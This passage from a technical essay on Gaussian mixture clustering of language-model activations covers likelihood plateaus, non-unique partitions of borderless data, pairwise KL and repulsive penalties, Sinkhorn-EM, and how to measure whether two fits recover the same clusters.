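Kasa and Rajan prove upper and lower bounds on $\tau$ that move further apart as $b$ moves away from 1. These bounds are weaker support than the simulations, because wider bounds allow more asymmetry without showing that it occurs. Also, each erf term equals the probability that the component gives a positive value minus the probability that it gives a negative one, so $\tau$ measures whether the whole fitted density puts more probability on one side of zero. In the case they plot, $b = 1$ makes the data an exact two-component mixture with weights 0.35 and 0.65, and even a perfect fit has a $\tau$ of about 0.11.

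### The likelihood plateau

Kasa and Rajan plotted a slice of the log-likelihood surface through a good and a bad clustering of the Pinwheel data. They took the parameters $\theta_1$ of the solution with an ARI of 0.941 and the parameters $\theta_2$ of the most likely solution, which has an ARI of 0.625. They calculated the log-likelihood at $\alpha\theta_1 + \beta\theta_2$ for values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The log-likelihood is nearly constant over a large region of the plot, although the two clusterings are very different.

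The plateau looks flat only because of the plot's scale. Of the two solutions, the inferior one has the better AIC by 41.5, which is about 21 nats in total but just 0.07 nats per point.

A slice through a space of 17 parameters can also miss a lot. Runs that start in different places settle at separate maxima, so there must be dips between them. Either the plot is too coarse to show these dips or they lie in other directions. The slice also depends on how the components are numbered, because adding the parameters of two solutions pairs component 1 of one with component 1 of the other.

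### Why more data do not help

With a fixed number of components, a larger sample brings the fit closer to the best approximation that number allows. If that approximation groups the points badly, more data only make the bad grouping more certain. For example, if the most likely Pinwheel solution kept its lead of 0.015 nats per point over the one with an ARI of 0.912, it would be ahead by about 460 nats with 30,000 points, compared with 4.6 nats with 300.

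Letting the number of components grow improves the fit but can split one group into several clusters. Beraha, Argiento and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Mixtures Models with Repulsive and Attractive Atoms*, give the example of groups that follow Student t distributions, which look like Gaussians with heavier tails. One Gaussian can't match both the centre and the tails of such a group. A narrow Gaussian inside a wide one can fit better, and adding a third can help further. No finite number matches the density exactly, so a method whose estimate approaches the true density as the data grow has to keep adding components. Beraha and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between estimating the density and finding the clusters.

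The BIC shows how sample size drives this growth. In one dimension, a new component adds three parameters, so it has to raise the total log-likelihood by $1.5 \log n$. A component that improves the average by 0.001 nats per point meets this requirement at about 14,000 points, and a later one that improves it by only 0.0001 nats does so at about 180,000. The benefit grows in proportion to $n$ and the penalty only in proportion to $\log n$, so any real improvement, however small, eventually justifies another component. For the Gemma mixtures, ten times as much data would lower the required improvement from 0.0023 to 0.00026 nats per activation.

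Bayesian methods that put a prior on the number of components have the same problem. If the model is correct, the posterior probability concentrates on the true number as the data grow. But Cai and colleagues proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) that if the model is even slightly misspecified, the posterior probability of any given finite number goes to zero. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) summarises the theorem's conditions, mainly that the mixture is identifiable and that the prior allows densities arbitrarily close to the true one. Gaussian mixtures are flexible enough to meet these conditions for a wide range of data.

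Non-Gaussian data may still have a true number of groups. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) mentions electrical recordings from several neurons at once. The number of neurons is definite, but usually nobody knows the exact shape of each neuron's cloud of signals. The count of Gaussians could then keep rising even though the number of neurons is fixed.

These theorems are about the number of clusters, and a partition can be more stable than the number of clusters in it. If the extra components hold only a few points in the tails, most pairs of points stay together or apart as before. *Bayesian cluster analysis* (Wade, 2023) finds empirically that estimates of the full clustering can behave quite differently from the posterior for the number of clusters. The theorems are therefore strong evidence against treating 32,000 components as 32,000 kinds of activation,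 but they don't show that every cluster is arbitrary.

### An illustration with no natural borders

The worst case is data with no gaps, like the circle of points that two components could halve in at least 99 equally good ways. More components don't remove the problem. Suppose $K$ equal Gaussians, evenly spaced around an evenly filled ring, cut it into $K$ equal arcs. Rotating them all around the ring by half an arc leaves the expected log-likelihood unchanged, but each new arc takes half of its points from one old arc and half from the next.

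The ARI between the two partitions follows from the shares of pairs, if there are many points. A random pair falls in the same arc with probability $1/K$ in either partition, and in the same arc in both with probability $1/(2K)$. Chance alone would make the last figure $1/K^2$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\frac{1}{2K} - \frac{1}{K^2}}{\frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{K^2}} = \frac{K/2 - 1}{K - 1}$$

For $K = 8$ this is 3/7, or 0.43. It rises towards 0.5 as $K$ grows, so cutting the ring more finely hardly helps.

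More dimensions make the disagreement much worse. Replace the ring with an evenly filled space of $m$ dimensions in which every axis loops back on itself, and divide it into a grid of $K$ equal cells. Shifting the grid by half a cell along every axis again leaves the expected likelihood unchanged. Each old cell now breaks into $2^m$ equal parts, so only one in $2^m$ of the pairs that were together stay together, and

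$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{2^{-m} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

With ten dimensions and three cells along each axis, there are 59,049 cells and the ARI is about 0.001. Two mixtures that fit the data equally well would then produce groupings that match barely more than expected by chance.

Half a cell is the worst possible shift. For a shift of a fraction $s$ of a cell along every axis, the term $2^{-m}$ becomes $\left((1-s)^2 + s^2\right)^m$. The table also gives the average over random shifts, where this term is $(2/3)^m$.

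| Data and number of cells | Shift of a tenth of a cell | Random shift, on average | Shift of half a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 8 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Ring, 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Two dimensions, 64 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Ten dimensions, 59,049 | 0.14 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

In a finite random sample, chance gaps between the points would break the tie by making one rotation fit slightly better than the others. In a fresh sample, a different rotation would fit best. These differences in average log-likelihood shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

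Real activations are not evenly spread, and even a mild concentration of points could fix a component's position. Having ten loadings per component also doesn't mean that the data vary equally in ten directions. If most of the variation within a region is along one or two directions, the low-dimensional rows of the table are a better guide. The ten-dimensional figure shows how bad the disagreement could get but is not an estimate for any language model.

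### Continuous variables in language models

Some activations do follow continuous curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track the number of characters since the last line break, although it receives only tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which form a twisting curve in that six-dimensional space. When the researchers replaced the part of an activation in this space with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about the line break, so the model uses the curve. They also trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, and found ten features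 that divide the curve into overlapping ranges. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. At most counts two features are active, so the change from one to the next is gradual, whereas a partition would need a sharp border.

Gurnee and colleagues asked whether these ten ranges are just "one discretization of the space among many". They found that crosscoders of three different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, which counts against the ring illustration. The researchers suggest that the start of the line of text acts as an anchor. Unlike a ring, a curve with ends has such a point. If a mixture cuts a straight segment into eight equal pieces, the ends fix all the borders, and a second fit with eight pieces will agree completely. A fit with nine equal pieces would agree only partly, with an ARI of 0.62. The larger crosscoders apparently didn't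 cut the curve more finely, although some features did split according to the width of the line of text.

This evidence doesn't carry over directly to mixtures, because a crosscoder has a different training objective. A mixture can usually gain likelihood by covering a curve with more and shorter pieces. But it might also leave the curve uncut, because character count is only one of many things in an activation. A mixture could group tokens by word and treat the count as variation inside each component, since ten loadings are enough to span the curve's six-dimensional space.

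Dates are closer to the ring, since December leads back to January. Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier researchers found similar curves for dates and for colours arranged by hue. If dates were spread evenly over the year, twelve components could divide them at the start of each month or in the middle. The ARI between those two partitions is 0.45, and a reader could make sense of either. In real text, however, the names of the months would probably shift the boundaries towards those of the calendar months. Language often marks boundaries like these, even in quantities that are continuous in the world.

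A simple curve may also describe only part of a variable's range. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a language model's character-count activations fit an ideal helix with an $R^2$ of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. The representation may break down for long lines, or it may just bend in some other way.

### Well-separated clumps

If the groups are far apart, their exact shape matters much less. Kasa and Rajan took four Gaussian clusters and added the same number of points from Student t distributions with the same centres. When the centres were 3 units from the origin, heavier tails made the fitted components overlap and differ in size. At 5 units, the contamination changed little except the direction in which the components stretched. Random noise had a similar effect at 3 units and did much less harm at 5.

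They also produced skewed clusters by cubing every coordinate of points drawn from three round Gaussians. As they moved the original centres apart, from coordinates of ±3 to ±7, the average ARI for EM rose from 0.16 to 1.00. The greater distance explains only part of this improvement, because cubing also distorts a cluster less when it lies far from zero relative to its width. The Student t experiment is better evidence for the effect of distance, since nothing else changed.

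More dimensions can help if the groups differ along many of them. In a later simulation with cubed data, Kasa and Rajan kept the gap between neighbouring centres the same in each coordinate and increased the number of coordinates from 2 to 20. The ARI for EM rose from 0.02 to 0.68, since small gaps in many coordinates add up to a large distance, though the datasets with more coordinates also had more points. In another simulation, with two clusters of equal size and random covariances, the ARI stayed around 0.1 or below at every dimension. Thousands of dimensions therefore don't guarantee that the groups in a network's activations are well separated.

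A Gaussian mixture can fit several components to one clump, even a perfectly isolated one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Repulsive Mixture Modeling with Matérn Point Processes* that slight departures from the Gaussian shape can produce overlapping components even in clearly clustered data. Two fits might then both separate closing brackets from everything else, yet divide the brackets differently. Merging the pieces would recover the group in both fits. But a theme that shades gradually into its neighbours, as many of the emotion regions in Llama may do, has no gap to show where the merging should stop.

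## Penalties on pairs of components: what they remove and what they leave

A mixture can have a high likelihood even when one component is far too wide or several components share one cluster. Statisticians have tried to prevent this by adding a term that compares components in pairs. Kasa and Rajan penalise components for being unlike each other, while repulsive priors do the opposite and give low probability to fits whose components are too similar or too close together.

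### The divergence between two Gaussians

Both approaches need a measure of how different two components are. For Gaussians in $d$ dimensions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N_1, \mathcal N_2) = \tfrac12\left[\log\frac{|\Sigma_2|}{|\Sigma_1|} - d + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^{-1}\Sigma_1) + (\mu_2-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma_2^{-1}(\mu_2-\mu_1)\right]$$

The logarithm compares the sizes of the two clouds, and the trace compares their spread direction by direction. The last term is the squared distance between the means, measured in units of the second component's spread. In one dimension, with $r = \sigma_1/\sigma_2$ as the ratio of the two widths, the formula becomes

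$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N_1, \mathcal N_2) = \tfrac12\left[r^2 - 1 - \log r^2 + \left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right)^2\right]$$

Let the first component have mean 0 and variance 1. Its divergence from various second components is then:

| Second component | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Mean 0, variance 4 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
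| Mean 3, variance 4 | 1.44 | 5.31 |

The two directions differ when the components have different widths. A narrow component gives almost no density to points far from its mean, so it fits data from a wide component very badly, while the wide component fits the narrow one's data tolerably.

### A penalty on unequal components

Kasa and Rajan sum these divergences over all pairs of components, once in each direction, and subtract them from the log-likelihood $\mathcal L$:

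$$\mathcal M = \mathcal L - w_1 \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N_j, \mathcal N_k) - w_2 \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N_k, \mathcal N_j)$$

In their experiments the two weights are equal, which stops the score from depending on how the components are numbered. The logarithms then cancel, and each pair lowers the score by $w$ times

$$J = \tfrac12\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^{-1}\Sigma_1) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2) - 2d + (\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top(\Sigma_1^{-1}+\Sigma_2^{-1})(\mu_1-\mu_2)\right]$$

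$J$ is zero for two identical components and grows as they come to differ in size, orientation or position. Because the score subtracts $J$, it penalizes differences between components and does not push them apart. Two duplicates on the same cluster incur no penalty. If the covariances stay fixed, moving two means closer always lowers the penalty. So does widening both components. For means 3 apart, $J$ is 9 when both variances are 1 and 2.25 when both are 4.

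Kasa and Rajan write that their penalty leads to "reduced overlap", and in their examples it does, although the formula does not reward separation. This is probably because, in an inferior clustering, one oversized component covers parts of its neighbours' clusters. The penalty makes that component more like the others, so it covers less of those clusters.

The penalty can therefore favour another kind of bad arrangement. With the three clusters at −5, 5 and 100, a fit can get stuck with one wide component at 0 and two components at 100. Summed over all pairs, $J$ is 20,150 for the correct fit and about 10,400 for the bad one. It is lower for the bad fit because the two components at 100 add nothing as a pair, and the width of the component at 0 makes the large distances count for less. With $w = 0.25$, the smallest positive weight that Kasa and Rajan tried, the bad fit would have the better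 total score on any sample of fewer than about 3,900 points.

On the Pinwheel data, where the main fault is an oversized component, the penalty works as intended. Kasa and Rajan report summed divergences in both directions for two solutions: 258 and 494 for a poor one, from a set with an average ARI of 0.652, and 127 and 64 for the best one, with an ARI of 0.941. The poor solution's log-likelihood is about 13 nats higher, but its divergences total 561 more, so any penalty weight above about 0.024 gives the best solution the higher score. In the slice of the likelihood surface that had looked like a plateau, the penalised score has one clear peak, at the good clustering. That slice passes through two solutions chosen in advance, so it doesn't show that the penalised score has only one peak overall.

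The penalty also prevents a component from collapsing onto a single point. As a component's standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero in one dimension, the log-likelihood gains about $\log(1/\sigma)$, but the divergence from a component of normal width grows like $1/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the gain is 4.6 nats and the divergence is at least 5,000. Kasa and Rajan prove that the penalised score has an upper limit, provided no component becomes arbitrarily wide.

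### From the penalty to an algorithm

The penalty makes EM impractical, because the covariance update no longer has a closed form and each mean's update depends on all the other means. Kasa and Rajan therefore use gradient descent with automatic differentiation. Their sequential initialization algorithm (SIA) first fits an ordinary mixture by EM or gradient descent, then maximises the penalised score starting from that fit. They choose the penalty weights so that the likelihood doesn't fall drastically, which keeps the second solution near the first. SIA therefore adjusts the first fit more than it searches for a new one, and its result can still depend on the random seed.

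To choose the weight, Kasa and Rajan try 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.25 and compare a score called MPKL. This is the largest gap, over all pairs of components, between the divergences in the two directions. For the last pair in the table above, the gap is 5.31 − 1.44, or about 3.9. MPKL measures asymmetry, although they describe it as an indicator of how well the clusters are separated, with lower values better. If all components have the same covariance, the gap is zero for every pair, even if the components lie almost on top of each other.

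For high-dimensional data with few points, Kasa and Rajan added a further penalty on each component's covariance determinant. In one example with 60 points in 200 dimensions, plain gradient descent gave one component most of the weight and reached an ARI of 0.037. Adding the pairwise penalty barely changed the ARI (0.048), because widening the other components was enough to reduce that penalty. Adding the determinant penalty as well raised the ARI to 0.35. The determinant penalty would be awkward for activations, because a covariance with variance 0.5 in each of 2,304 dimensions has a determinant of about $10^{-694}$, too small for a computer's ordinary number format.

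### Where the scores improve, and where they don't

The gains are largest when the data depart most from the model. When Kasa and Rajan contaminated four Gaussian clusters with points from a very heavy-tailed Student t distribution (three degrees of freedom), the penalty raised the ARI from 0.37 to 0.79. With five degrees of freedom the ARI rose only from 0.79 to 0.82, and with ten it stayed at 0.87. On the skewed clusters made by cubing Gaussian data, SIA scored 0.52 at the smallest separation, against 0.31 for gradient descent and 0.16 for EM. At the largest separation all three scored close to 1, with SIA slightly lower than the other two.

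The 2023 version of the work repeats the cubing experiment with the clusters on a line, in 2 to 20 dimensions, for twenty combinations of dimension and separation. SIA's average ARI is 0.11 above EM's but only 0.03 above that of gradient descent without the penalty. Since SIA is also a gradient method, the second comparison is the fairer test of the penalty, and it suggests that most of the advantage over EM came from the optimiser. In two dimensions, SIA did worse at every separation than Mclust, a standard program that fits mixtures under 14 different sets of covariance constraints. At the widest separation, Mclust scored 0.447 and SIA scored 0.281.

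Kasa and Rajan also used ten real datasets with known groups. Two of these have few points for their number of dimensions (168 points in 148 dimensions and 130 points in 206). EM failed to run on them, and SIA's ARI was no higher than 0.11. The other eight gave the following ARIs:

| Dataset | EM | Gradient descent | Mclust | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.462 | 0.375 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Iris | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
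| Abalone | 0.121 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.130 |
| Breast cancer | 0.593 | 0.213 | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Crabs | 0.818 | 0 | 0.322 | 0.822 |
| Wholesale customers | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.188 |
| Ceramics | 0.783 | 0.910 | 1.0 | 0.866 |
| Pulsar candidates (HTRU) | 0.349 | 0.348 | 0.344 | 0.402 |

SIA ranks first on seven of the eight datasets, but its lead over EM is 0.02 or less on four of them. On the ceramics data, SIA made the result of gradient descent worse.

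The wine data, chemical measurements of 178 wines from three grape varieties, show how much the result depends on which fit is chosen. With three components, the EM run in the table has a log-likelihood of −2,901.0. A second EM run has a log-likelihood of −2,915.7 and an ARI of 0.62, almost the same as SIA's 0.63. The penalty therefore led to a clustering hardly better than one EM found without it, but it did provide a reason to prefer such a clustering over one with a higher likelihood. MPKL supports the same choice, at 52 for the second EM run and 230 for the one in the table.

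MPKL was less helpful for choosing the number of clusters. The fit with the lowest MPKL, 2.3, has two components, while the fit with the highest ARI, 0.67, has four. Kasa and Rajan recommend a three-component fit after also considering the AIC.

The SIA paper acknowledges that the method does worse when the true clusters differ in volume. This matters for activations because a network's clusters probably differ in volume, and a penalty on unequal components would tend to widen the narrow regions for single words and shrink the broad thematic ones.

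### Priors that push components apart

Petralia, Rao and Dunson (2012), in *Repulsive Mixtures*, start from a different complaint. A Bayesian mixture usually draws each component's parameters independently from the same prior. Nothing then discourages two components from landing in nearly the same place, and the posterior often gives a lot of weight to components that the data don't need. Their prior multiplies the usual independent factors $g_0$ by a repulsion term:

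$$\pi(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K) \propto \prod_{k} g_0(\theta_k)\ \prod_{j<k} \exp\!\left(-\tau\,\rho_{jk}^{-\nu}\right)$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters of component $k$, $\rho_{jk}$ is a distance between components $j$ and $k$, and $\tau$ and $\nu$ set the strength and shape of the repulsion. With $\tau = \nu = 1$, the factor for a pair is 0.82 at distance 5, 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.00005 at distance 0.1. The factor is zero at distance zero, so exact duplicates are impossible. A second version uses only the factor for the closest pair instead of the product over all pairs.

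Petralia and colleagues offer two choices of distance. The first is twice the quantity $J$ above, so they penalise a small $J$, whereas Kasa and Rajan penalise a large one. This choice discourages duplicate components but allows a narrow component to sit inside a wide one, which heavy-tailed data may require. The second is the ordinary distance between the means, which also discourages placing a narrow component inside a wide one and is meant for clustering.

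Repulsion removes much of the weight on redundant components. When a mixture of up to six components was fitted to 1,000 points from a single Gaussian, the largest component had an average weight of 0.53 under an ordinary prior and 0.87 under a repulsive one. The density estimate was slightly worse under the repulsive prior, with its divergence from the true density rising from 0.003 to 0.004. In a test on two poorly separated Gaussians, repulsion reduced the weight on unneeded components from 0.21 to 0.09 and the error in grouping pairs of points from 0.24 to 0.13.

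Misspecified data remained difficult. For 1,000 points from one heavy-tailed Student t distribution, repulsion cut the weight on unneeded components from 0.30 to 0.10, but the grouping error fell only from 0.65 to 0.46, and the model still split the points into several clusters.

In the iris data, repulsion made a real species harder to distinguish. The data contain 50 flowers from each of three species, two of which have similar measurements. Under the repulsive prior, the three largest components had average weights of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.08, so the fit mostly describes two groups. Petralia and colleagues regard two or three groups as reasonable given the measurements.

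### Repulsion without losing the density

Xie and Xu (2017), in *Bayesian Repulsive Gaussian Mixture Model*, show that with enough data, a mixture whose components are pushed apart can still match a density that needs close ones. They put a prior on the number of components and apply repulsion only to the means, for instance through the factor $\rho/(g_0+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the distance between two means and $g_0$ is here a number that sets the strength of the repulsion. If the true density is a finite or infinite mixture of Gaussians with bounded widths, the posterior approaches it at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$, which is similar to the rate for ordinary independent priors.

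They also give an upper bound on the posterior probability of using at least $N$ components. The bound includes a factor that is 1 without repulsion and drops below 1 when the repulsion is strong enough. This fits the simulations of Petralia and colleagues, but the theorem is weak support because the bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of points. For 1,000 points in one dimension, with the components and the prior on their means both having variance 1, that factor is $e^{500}$. The bound is therefore informative only for very large $N$.

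Beraha and colleagues develop a common theory for priors that treat the means as random points in space. One repulsive example is the determinantal point process, where the density of a set of points depends on the determinant of their similarity matrix. When two points nearly coincide, their rows in the matrix are nearly equal, so the determinant is close to zero. In one of their examples, the similarity of two points at distance $\rho$ is proportional to $\exp(-\rho^2/0.3)$. Compared with independent placement, a pair of means 0.1 apart is then about 6% as common, and a pair 0.5 apart about 81%.

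Their more original proposal groups component means together instead of pushing them apart. Its prior, a shot-noise Cox process, scatters several means around each of several hidden centres. All the components around one centre form a single cluster, so the model produces two partitions, a fine one by component and a coarse one by centre. The model can then fit a heavy-tailed group with two or three Gaussians and still count it as one cluster.

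Neither kind of prior is better in general. In simulations with corrupted observations, Beraha and colleagues found that repulsive mixtures recovered the underlying signal while attractive and ordinary ones overfitted. With heavy-tailed data, the attractive mixture gave a better density estimate and better clusters than the repulsive one. It is unknown which of these cases activations resemble. The attractive model does fit the finding that, in language models, a theme such as emotions often covers several neighbouring components. Repulsion would reduce the number of those components, whereas attraction would keep them and label them as a group.

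### Forcing each component to take its share

Another approach changes the loss itself instead of adding a term about pairs. In ordinary EM with fixed weights, a component with a weight of one third can still end up responsible for two thirds of the points. Sinkhorn-EM, an algorithm from 2020, prevents this by temporarily adjusting the weights in each expectation step until every component's average responsibility equals its assigned share. The maximisation step stays the same. *On model-based clustering with entropic optimal transport* (Mena, 2026) analyses and extends the algorithm. Optimal transport studies how to move mass between two distributions as efficiently as possible. Here the data must fill components of fixed capacity, and an entropy term keeps the assignments soft.

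The resulting loss is never lower than the negative log-likelihood, and the two are equal at the true parameters if the model is correct. With unlimited data, both then have the same best solution. The new loss has fewer bad local minima because, with equal weights, the component means at any stationary point must average to the mean of the data. The clusters at −5, 5 and 100 have an overall mean of 33.3, but the bad arrangement at 0, 100 and 100 averages 66.7, so Sinkhorn-EM can't converge there.

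Mena proves a version of this. If the true clusters form two groups with a large enough gap between them, no stationary point can have more components close to one group than that group has clusters. The theorem assumes unlimited data from round clusters with equal weights and a common, known width $\sigma$. The required gap grows with the number of clusters $K$. To rule out two components on a single outlying cluster, the gap must exceed about $0.4K\sigma$, which is 1.2 standard deviations for three clusters and 400 for 1,000.

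The arithmetic works only if the weights are fixed. If they could change to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the bad arrangement would have a weighted average of 33.3 and would pass the test. Mena describes a way to learn the weights. In simulations, the method still did better than EM and k-means when the true weights were nearly equal, but it recovered the centres no better than they did when the weights were very unequal.

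Mena found that EM and k-means matched Sinkhorn-EM with up to about ten clusters, once each method kept the best of five starts. Sinkhorn-EM's advantage was clearest with more clusters, although it also got worse as their number rose. It did well at separating neurons in microscope images of the roundworm *C. elegans*, where EM often merged two neighbouring cells into one component. A region for a common punctuation mark may hold thousands of times as many activations as one for a rare word, so mixtures of activations are closer to the case of very unequal cluster sizes, where Sinkhorn-EM had no advantage.

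### Rotating all the components together

All these methods can change which kind of solution wins, but on data without borders the winner still has many equally good copies. Take the evenly filled ring, and rotate a whole fit about its centre. If $R$ is the rotation matrix, each mean becomes $R\mu_k$ and each covariance becomes $R\Sigma_kR^\top$. Because $R^\top R = I$, the distance term in the divergence doesn't change:

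$$(R\mu_2-R\mu_1)^\top (R\Sigma_2R^\top)^{-1}(R\mu_2-R\mu_1) = (\mu_2-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma_2^{-1}(\mu_2-\mu_1)$$

The traces, the determinants and the plain distances between means don't change either. The expected likelihood also stays the same, because the ring looks the same after any rotation. The penalised score is therefore identical for every rotated copy, whatever the penalty's weight and whether it attracts or repels. Sinkhorn-EM has the same problem, because its loss depends only on the shares and on the density that each component gives to the data.

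Repulsion can even increase the disagreement between partitions. If it reduces the number of arcs dividing a ring from eight to four, the ARI between two partitions offset by half an arc falls from 0.43 to 0.33. With two arcs, the ARI is zero.

Very strong attraction removes the tie. As $w$ grows in Kasa and Rajan's score, the components become more alike until they all coincide at the centre of the ring. The fit is then unique but has only one cluster, which is arguably the right answer for a ring. Wade reports something similar for evenly spread data, using an ordinary Bayesian mixture with no pairwise penalty. The posterior was spread over various arbitrary partitions, but when the width of the clusters was also estimated, the most probable clustering nearly always had just one cluster.

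A prior can break the tie if it depends on the absolute positions of the components as well as on pairs of them. The factor $g_0$ in the prior of Petralia and colleagues can do this if it is off-centre or elongated. A determinantal process restricted to a square can also do it, because the probability of a set of means then depends on how close they are to the edges. The borders between clusters would then be repeatable, but they would depend on where the analyst put the square.

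### Choosing the strength

Every pairwise penalty needs a strength, and the data don't determine it. Petralia and colleagues raise $\tau$ until the typical distance between components under their prior exceeds that under an ordinary prior by four standard deviations. This is a sensible default, but the choice of four is a convention. The scale of Kasa and Rajan's weight $w$ is ambiguous, because they define $\mathcal L$ as an average per point but report totals in their results. With 100 million activations, the same $w$ is 100 million times as strong relative to the average as it is relative to the total.

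A repulsive prior of fixed strength loses its influence as data accumulate. Suppose two equally common clusters in one dimension have variance 1 and means 2 apart. Fitting them with two components instead of one wide one raises the log-likelihood by about 0.01 nats per point, or about 1 nat for 100 points and 10 nats for 1,000. With $\tau = 5$ and $\nu = 1$, the repulsion penalty is 2.5 nats, which is enough to prevent the split at 100 points but not at 1,000. This is harmless if the two clusters are real. But the log-likelihood gain also grows with the data when the second component only improves the fit to one non-Gaussian cluster, and with 100 million activations a penalty of a few nats would not prevent that split.

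Xie and Xu mention that the repulsion could grow with the sample size, but warn that this may slow the convergence of the density. It could also merge rare groups that are clearly distinct. For example, two senses of one word might lie ten standard deviations apart and together make up 0.01% of the activations. Separating them would gain about 0.94 nats for each of those activations, but only 0.000094 averaged over the whole dataset. If $\nu = 1$, a repulsion that imposes a penalty of 0.001 per activation at a distance of one standard deviation would still impose 0.0001 at ten, slightly more than the gain from separating the two senses. The setting that removes an artificial split in a common cluster would therefore also merge these two senses, even though they hardly overlap.

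The choice of distance involves a similar risk. Two thin clusters may be far apart relative to their width but close relative to the typical distance between centroids. Repulsion between means would penalize them as near-duplicates, while repulsion based on $J$ would not.

Changing the strength of the repulsion also changes the partition, even where a single strength would give a repeatable result. If weak repulsion cuts a straight, evenly filled segment into eight equal pieces and stronger repulsion cuts it into five, the two partitions have an ARI of only 0.55.

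The evidence for all these methods comes from simulations and data such as wines, flowers, galaxies and images of neurons. Shafran and colleagues fitted their language-model mixtures by likelihood alone, so their results don't show what a pairwise penalty would do to activations. The test closest to their setting is by Kasa and Rajan, who used mixtures of factor analyzers on 100 simulated points in 200 dimensions, with two clusters. Their method, including the extra term for high dimensions, raised the ARI from 0.52 to 0.75. With ten dimensions, both scores were close to zero.

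Because the components in the mixtures of Shafran and colleagues share their noise, they can differ in shape only along their ten loadings. The distance between the means would therefore probably dominate $J$, and Kasa and Rajan's penalty would mostly pull the means together. The penalty would also take a lot of computation, since 32,000 components form about 512 million pairs. A researcher could estimate it from a random sample of pairs at each step, but would then have to check that the sample includes enough close neighbours, because repulsion is meant to separate those pairs.

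## Measuring whether two fits found the same groups

A second run of any clustering method may give different clusters, and there are two common ways to measure the difference. One compares the partitions by checking whether both fits group the same activations together. The other pairs each cluster in one fit with a cluster in the other and measures how similar their centroids are. Two fits can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

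### Comparing members and comparing centroids

The ARI is the usual score for comparing partitions. It works even if the two fits have different numbers of clusters or come from different networks, as long as both cluster the same tokens. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) point out that the Fowlkes–Mallows index doesn't correct for chance and that the V-measure favours larger numbers of clusters.

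Because the ARI counts pairs, large clusters dominate it. Suppose two fits agree exactly on two clusters, each with 45% of the activations, but divide the remaining 10% into 100 equal clusters in unrelated ways. The ARI is 0.9996, although only 2 of the 102 clusters reappear. Each large cluster has 450 times as many members as a small one, so it has about 200,000 times as many pairs. A few common tokens make up much of any text, so two mixtures could have a high ARI even if they disagree completely about rare words.

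To compare centroids, a researcher computes the cosine similarity between every centroid in one fit and every centroid in the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For example, the centroids of one fit might point at angles of 0 and 40 degrees, and those of another at 30 and 75 degrees. The algorithm pairs 0 with 30 (cosine 0.87) and 40 with 75 (0.82), and both pairs count as matches at a threshold of 0.7. Pairing the two closest centroids first, 40 with 30 (0.98), would leave 0 with 75 (0.26), which is below the threshold.

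Centroids can match even when the borders between clusters have moved a long way. If two fits each divide an evenly filled ring into eight equal arcs, but the second fit's borders are rotated by half an arc, the ARI is 0.43. Each centroid turns by only 22.5 degrees, so every matched pair has a cosine of 0.92 and all eight clusters count as matches. With 1,000 arcs, the same half-arc rotation gives a cosine above 0.9999 and an ARI of 0.50.

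A threshold of 0.7 is too lenient on the eight-arc ring, because neighbouring arcs of the same fit have a cosine of 0.707 and would count as a match. A matching score therefore needs a baseline, such as the similarity of each centroid to its nearest neighbour within its own fit. Comparing 0.7 with the near-zero cosine of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions can make a match look stronger than it is, because clusters with related themes don't point in random directions.

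Researchers can also match clusters by their members. Rumbelow used a similar method to compare the regions of Exemplar Partitioning with the features of a public SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Rumbelow took up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens for each region and each feature, then measured overlap as twice the number of shared tokens divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. With 203 regions, the best overlap for each region averaged 0.34, and nearly one region in five had a feature with an overlap above 0.5. Because this comparison uses only the highest-scoring tokens, it too would miss most changes at a border.

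The loadings of an MFA need different treatment, because rotating them in latent space doesn't change the fit. Suppose one fit has the loadings $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and another has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees in latent space. Matching them one by one, ignoring signs, gives cosines of 0.89 and 0.45. Only one match would pass a threshold of 0.7, although the two components are identical. Comparing the matrices $WW^\top$ avoids this problem.

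### What can change between two fits

Two fits can differ in their seed, their sample of activations, their number of components, or the network that produced the activations. To find out where a disagreement comes from, a researcher has to change one of these at a time.

If only the seed changes, any disagreement is due to the fitting procedure. To test the effect of the sample, a researcher can fit one mixture to each half of the data, then use both mixtures to assign a third set of activations to clusters. A new sample also changes the starting point if the initial centres are data points, so this result is useful only when compared with the disagreement from changing the seed alone.

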